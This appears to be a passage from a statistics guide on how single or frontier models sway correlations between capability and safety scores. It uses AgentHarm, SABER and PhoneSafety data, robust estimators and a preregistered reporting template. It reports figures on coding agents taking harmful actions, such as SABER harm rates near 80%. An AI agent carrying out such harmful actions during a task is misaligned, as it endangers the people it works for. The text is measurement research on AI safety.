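One view is that a correlation that rests on one or two of the most capable models is too fragile to use. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* leans toward this view. It warns that its largest model, LLaMA-13B, strongly influences one of its correlations, and that removing a single model can eliminate or reverse another. The second warning may rest on an error. The bootstrap interval for that correlation is −0.76 to −0.36, but the leave-one-out range is −0.03 to 0.44. The estimate from all the models should normally lie inside both, and they don't overlap,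 so one of them may have the wrong sign.

The other view is that the strongest models are the ones people most want to know about, and that they may show a real change in how capability and safety are related. This view is harder to find argued outright in print, but there is evidence that such changes can happen. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher harm rate than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% against 72.4%) and failed through incapability less often (13.8% against 26.1%). *SABER* suggests that better execution created more opportunities for harm. If the two outcomes don't overlap, however, the harm rate among cases without an incapability failure fell from 98% to 92% (own arithmetic), so the newer model behaved slightly better when it was able to act.

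In the 18-model example, we can test whether o3-mini, the most capable model, breaks the trend. The line fitted to the other 17 models predicts a safety score of 0.57 for it, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.10, which covers nearly the whole scale. Its actual score of 0.77 is therefore no evidence that the trend changes. Testing more models at o3-mini's level would help only up to a point, because the line there is uncertain by about 0.29 in either direction (own arithmetic). Testing models between Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3-mini would help fill the gap.

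The three strongest models in PhoneSafety are a better case for keeping frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed 2.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from different developers, and when they took a relevant action, all three chose the safe one 81% to 88% of the time. Deleting them changes the correlation from 0.24 to −0.67, but because all three behave similarly, the change is unlikely to be due to one odd model. Capability may not explain their safety, though. Four of the other five models are specialised for operating screens, so the difference may come from the type of model or its safety training.

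The fragility objection is therefore convincing for a single frontier model, but much less so for several models from different developers that agree. In both cases it is better to keep the influential models in the main estimate and also report the result without them. A claim that the relationship changes at the frontier needs several frontier models from different developers, and enough models just below them to establish the earlier trend.

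### What robust estimators fix

Some estimators limit the influence of extreme models without deleting them by hand. The table applies several to the 18-model example (own arithmetic).

| Estimator | All 18 | Without Llama-3.1-8B | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.16 | 0.33 | Extreme scores have a large effect |
| Spearman | 0.11 | 0.29 | An unusual pair of ranks still matters |
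| Kendall | 0.10 | 0.22 | Related models count as separate evidence |
| Winsorized | 0.14 | 0.25 | Unusual combinations of ordinary scores remain |
| Equal weight per developer | −0.02 | 0.07 | Developers with one model gain influence |
| Within developers | 0.28 | 0.59 | One large developer can dominate |

Kendall's correlation compares every pair of models. It counts the pairs in which the more capable model also has the higher safety score, subtracts the pairs in which it has the lower one, and divides by the total number of pairs, with a small adjustment for ties. Here, the two orders match in 83 pairs and are opposite in 68, and two pairs are tied. Each model is in only 17 of the 153 pairs, so its influence is limited. Kendall values are usually closer to zero than Spearman values for the same data, so the 40% threshold from *Safetywashing* doesn't apply to them.

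A winsorized correlation replaces the most extreme scores with less extreme ones before calculating Pearson's coefficient. In the table, the fourth-lowest value of each score replaces the three lowest, and the fourth-highest replaces the three highest. Winsorizing adjusts capability and safety separately, so Llama-3.1-8B remains a weak model with a high safety score.

A skipped correlation instead removes models that lie far from the main group when both scores are considered together, then calculates the correlation from the rest. By the ordinary measure of distance, none of the 18 models exceeds the usual 97.5% limit (own arithmetic), so this method would probably remove none of them. In other samples, it can automatically remove a frontier model, whatever the reason for its unusual scores.

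Weighting developers equally stops a developer with many models from dominating the estimate. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) took a related approach in a study of forecasting skill. Its 28 models included two names for the same Mistral model, so it repeated the analysis with one model from each of 16 release lines and again with one from each of seven providers. But equal weighting can make a developer's only model more influential. In the 18-model example, Claude-3-Haiku is Anthropic's only model, so it gets an eighth of the total weight. Deleting it then raises the correlation by 0.23, twice as much as without weighting. Equal weighting also doesn't guarantee that different developers' models provide independent evidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

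A multilevel model estimates the overall relationship while allowing each developer its own average level of safety. In the simplest version, the estimated slope lies between the ordinary regression slope and the within-developer slope. Four of the eight developers have only one model here, so they provide no information about the relationship within developers. OpenAI accounts for 71% of the capability spread within developers, and its six models rank in the same order on GPQA and AgentHarm safety. Removing OpenAI changes the within-developer correlation from 0.28 to −0.70 (own arithmetic). A more complex model could give each developer its own slope, but eight developers are too few to estimate how much those slopes vary.

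No estimator in the table can show whether Llama-3.1-8B refused or failed. If the safety score is wrong or measures the wrong thing, changing the correlation formula won't correct the score.

### Rules fixed before the results

The table also shows how easily a researcher could pick a convenient result. Someone who wants AgentHarm to look unrelated to capability could report −0.02, arguing that equal weighting prevents one developer from dominating. To make it look related, they could compare models within developers, leave out Llama-3.1-8B because its score might reflect inability, and report 0.59. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the researcher tried the other. Deleting a model after seeing the result therefore invites selective reporting, even when the researcher is honest.

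A rule fixed beforehand removes much of this freedom and makes an exclusion more credible. Gringras preregistered the exclusion of the empty answers, putting the rule on record before the main analysis, and he reports GPT-5.2's result with and without those answers. He also discloses that he used scores from a pilot run despite having said he wouldn't. With GPT-5.2 excluded, a planned test of whether the gap grows with safety training gave a correlation of 0.10, but it included only five models, too few for a reliable estimate.

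For a study like the 18-model example, the rule could be:

- Run the harmless versions of the tasks on every model, and report separately any model that scores below 30%.
- Record refusals and malformed tool calls for every model.
- Repeat the analysis without each model, and without each developer.
- Keep the full-roster Pearson correlation as the main result, whatever the deletions show.

The 30% limit is only an example, and the researcher should choose the actual limit from pilot runs on models outside the study. If an unexpected error turns up later, the researcher should still correct it, explain the change and show the original result.

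### A completed reporting template

The following template uses the 18-model example. The last row records that nobody fixed a rule for this correlation before seeing the scores.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Fixed-roster description only, with no inference to other models |
| Roster | 18 API models from eight developers, released in 2024–25 |
| Left out | Command-R, Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1 (no valid AgentHarm result); Qwen3-32B (failed R-Judge) |
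| Capability score | GPQA accuracy reported by developers |
| Safety score | AgentHarm, which mixes refusals with failed attempts |
| Estimate | Pearson 0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.58); Spearman 0.11 |
| One model deleted | 0.04 (o3-mini) to 0.33 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Two models deleted | −0.09 (o3-mini and Mixtral-8x22B) to 0.51 (Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku) |
| One developer deleted | −0.19 (Mistral) to 0.38 (Meta) |
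| Downloadable models | 0.12 (eight models, −0.64 to 0.76) |
| Closed models | 0.03 (ten models, −0.61 to 0.65) |
| Influential models | Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini, both kept |
| Timing of decisions | After seeing the scores |

Filling in the exclusions shows that the audit left Qwen3-32B out of the 18 models only because of its R-Judge result. Qwen3-32B has an AgentHarm score, so a study of GPQA and AgentHarm alone should include it.

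The data support this sentence: "Among these 18 models, AgentHarm safety had a weak positive correlation with GPQA accuracy (0.16), but the sign changed when we removed one developer's models, and the safety score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts." The data don't show that AgentHarm has a low correlation with capability in general, because the interval reaches 0.58. If the estimate stayed the same, we would need nearly 60 independent models to bring the upper end below 0.40 (own arithmetic).
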